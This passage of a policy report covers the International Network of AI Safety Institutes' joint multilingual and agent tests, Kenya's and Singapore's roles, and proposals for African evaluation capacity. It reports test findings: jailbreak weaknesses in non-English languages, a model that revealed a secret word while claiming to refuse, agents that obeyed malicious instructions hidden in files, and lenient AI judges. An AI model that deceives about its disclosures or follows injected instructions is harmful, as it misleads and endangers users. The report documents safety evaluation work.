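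Almost no governments except those of producer states can compel developers. The main exception is the EU, which has a large market. Even a hundred governments without such powers would get only what developers chose to give them. This is a reason to include the United States or the EU in a testing group, but it doesn't justify excluding other countries, even if developers would prefer to supervise fewer testers.

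### The Network's three joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three joint tests the Network had published by October 2026.

| | Pilot | Multilingual test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models |
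| Already public? | Yes | Yes, both | One was open-weight; unclear for the other, a closed model |
| Languages | 14, including Swahili and Yoruba | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Leaders | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other participants | Not named | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; the US commented on the cybersecurity part | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |

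At least four of the five models were open-weight, so people outside the Network could have tested them too. The exercises therefore provide a lot of evidence about how institutes work together, but very little about access to unreleased models.

The pilot was mainly practice. According to NIST, the members knew that their tests, especially in maths and reading, were probably too easy for current models, but they wanted to learn how to run tests jointly. American testers ran the 14-language part. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

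The multilingual test looked at whether safeguards work outside English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the six other participants.

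The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran them on the two models, another AI model judged the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its judgments. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that on average 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

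The models' weaknesses in Kiswahili were larger than the averages show. Jailbreaking scores in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili each fell to about 50 per cent for at least one model. In some categories the two models' Kiswahili scores differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan buyer would have good reason to ask which model a product uses. Kenyan reviewers also found a model that gave away a secret word while saying it wouldn't. In another case, the AI judge failed to recognise a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

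Some of the strangest answers were in Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers in India. When testers asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, the model replied in a mix of Telugu and English about where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Automated judging doesn't simply get worse as a language gets less common on the internet. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 per cent of the Telugu answers and 18.9 per cent of the Japanese ones, but on no more than 5 per cent of those in Kiswahili.

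Vij and colleagues treat these results as indicative, because most came from a single run and a few reviewers. Literal translation also caused problems. For example, one prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, noted that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was harmless there. Testers who don't know the local law can mistake a correct answer for a dangerous one.

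**The agent test** gave models simulated tools, such as email or banking software, and checked for fraud and leaks of private information. To pass, an agent had to refuse a harmful task, or complete a harmless one without obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. Not every failure was dangerous, because in English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks through being unable to carry them out.

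English did slightly better overall, but the testers found no consistent pattern between languages. *MAPS* (2025), a benchmark that translates four existing agent tests into 11 languages, found that agents were less safe outside English. The Network's test may have been too small to detect such a difference. With 156 tasks per language, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even if the tasks were a perfect random sample.

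The AI judges disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were also mostly too lenient, so an institute that relied on automated scores in these languages could pass an unsafe agent and would need fluent speakers to find out.

### What did Kenya and Singapore add?

Singapore was central to all three exercises. It ran the main multilingual tests on its own platform, Moonshot, wrote the instructions for reviewers and led the analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom have been the Network's two most active testers, and Singapore is part of the Global South if the term is defined by Group of 77 membership. But Singapore is a rich country with an established institute, so its record is weak evidence of what a poorer member could do.

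Kenya's role grew between the second and third tests. It began by reviewing Kiswahili answers and writing the analysis of them. For the third test, it also wrote ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, about an eighth of the fraud tasks. Most of the rest came from public benchmarks. Ten tasks are too few to measure a model's safety in Kenya, but they meant that an international test included risks Kenyans had chosen.

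Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The leaders ran Kenya's tasks and scored them by their own rules, so the paper rates Kenya's independence as "minimal". Wealth may not be the reason, since Canada has no recorded model runs either. Both countries may have preferred to focus on languages, or the reports may have left out some of their work.

The paper also notes that Kenya had no documented right to repeat the tests. That was probably a small obstacle for the multilingual test, because Singapore put the prompts in a public repository and both models were open-weight. Kenya mainly needed computing power and staff to repeat it, and any country outside the Network would need the same.

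Membership didn't determine which languages the institutes covered. They tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, and the pilot covered Swahili and Yoruba with no recorded African role in the analysis. Having Kenya as a member didn't make the AI judges reliable in Swahili. Kenya did contribute reviewers who could explain why an answer was wrong, and its own idea of what to test. A contract with a Kenyan university might have provided the reviewers, but a contractor usually has less say over which tests are chosen.

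Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. With open-weight models this would cost little and reveal no secrets, so it's hard to see a good objection. Sumaya Nur Adan also co-wrote the "bystanders" paper and the African agenda, so the three papers' support for wider participation is not fully independent.

Her 2026 paper refers to a "Kenya AISI" with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, which conflicts with the other evidence that Kenya has no institute. The joint tests had four credited Kenyan contributors. One of them, Stephanie Kasaon, is also an author of the African agenda, which lists her affiliation as the AI Action Lab and says that no African country hosts a dedicated safety institute. A small team working on the government's behalf would fit both descriptions.

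### Would frontier testing catch the main harms?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that even if every country joined the Network, this wouldn't protect people in the Global South from the harm they already face from ordinary systems that score, sort and monitor them, because the safety institutes don't examine those systems.

For example, they audited a Latin American child-welfare system that predicted which children the authorities would separate from their families, which happened to about 3 in every 1,000. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, but at the threshold officials used, it missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none. Testing Claude or Kimi K3 would not have revealed these problems, because the system was a statistical model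 that used government records.

The argument is weaker about the Network's own work. A group of experts separate from the Network, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard call it the Network's first report and take its focus on frontier risks as evidence of the Network's priorities. The Network's joint tests covered privacy, fraud and crime in languages including Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi, so its interests are somewhat broader than the paper suggests.

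Frontier models and everyday services are also becoming harder to separate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's foundation assessed a chatbot-like service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India, and found no structured defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. In the joint tests, at least one model's protection against this kind of attack was especially weak in Kiswahili. A developer who knew that could choose a different model or add a filter.

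The objection is therefore right about scoring systems like the child-welfare one and only partly right about services that use large language models. Governments need to audit both. A lack of money makes this harder, but so do governments' priorities. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which about $21 million, less than half a per cent, is for oversight and governance.

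### Two attempts to widen participation

The **Global South Network for Trustworthy AI**, launched on 20 February 2026, comes closer to what Galdon Clavell and Magaard want. At the launch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a founding partner, announced five projects for the following year, Digital Watch reported. Three cover multilingual tests, gender-related harms and health care. The other two are meant to develop better evaluation methods, starting with AI's effects on jobs, and guidance for governments that buy AI systems.

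The guidance on buying AI could matter most. A health ministry can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model, but it can refuse to buy a product that fails a test in the languages its patients speak. It is unclear how far the five projects have got. Aneja allowed a year for them, until February 2027.

The network gives its members some testing capacity, mainly for products already in use. It also lets researchers and campaigners speak jointly, though governments can ignore them. It doesn't provide access to unreleased models, and neither would the usage data that companies promised in New Delhi to share.

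Other organisations are already building similar tests. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, came out of a public challenge run with Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba account for 69 per cent of the benchmark, and at least five other African languages have smaller shares. It covers more African languages than the Network's three joint tests, as far as the Network's reports show.

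An African AI safety institute is still a proposal. Segun and colleagues included it in a five-point plan in 2025, which also called for protecting the human rights of the most vulnerable, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum on AI safety, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states they assessed had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Liz Orembo was still calling for a regional institute in 2026, and the declaration that Kenya is drafting with other governments would not create one.

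Such an institute could start small. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and rated two as highly independent. In one, South African universities labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested models on them, using their own computers and paid cloud services with no outside funding. In the other, Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on advanced chips to study speech recognition. Neither project tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, which would cost much more, but both show that Africa has people who can design and run evaluations.

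These projects depended on short-term grants, volunteers or both, so a permanent budget would probably help more than another one-off project. A regional institute could also give African governments a stronger voice if the Network gave it a seat, as it has for the EU. Access to unreleased models would be the hardest thing to get. None of the 12 projects had any on record. An African institute would have to ask developers for it, as UK AISI does, but would have less money and a much smaller technical staff to offer in return.
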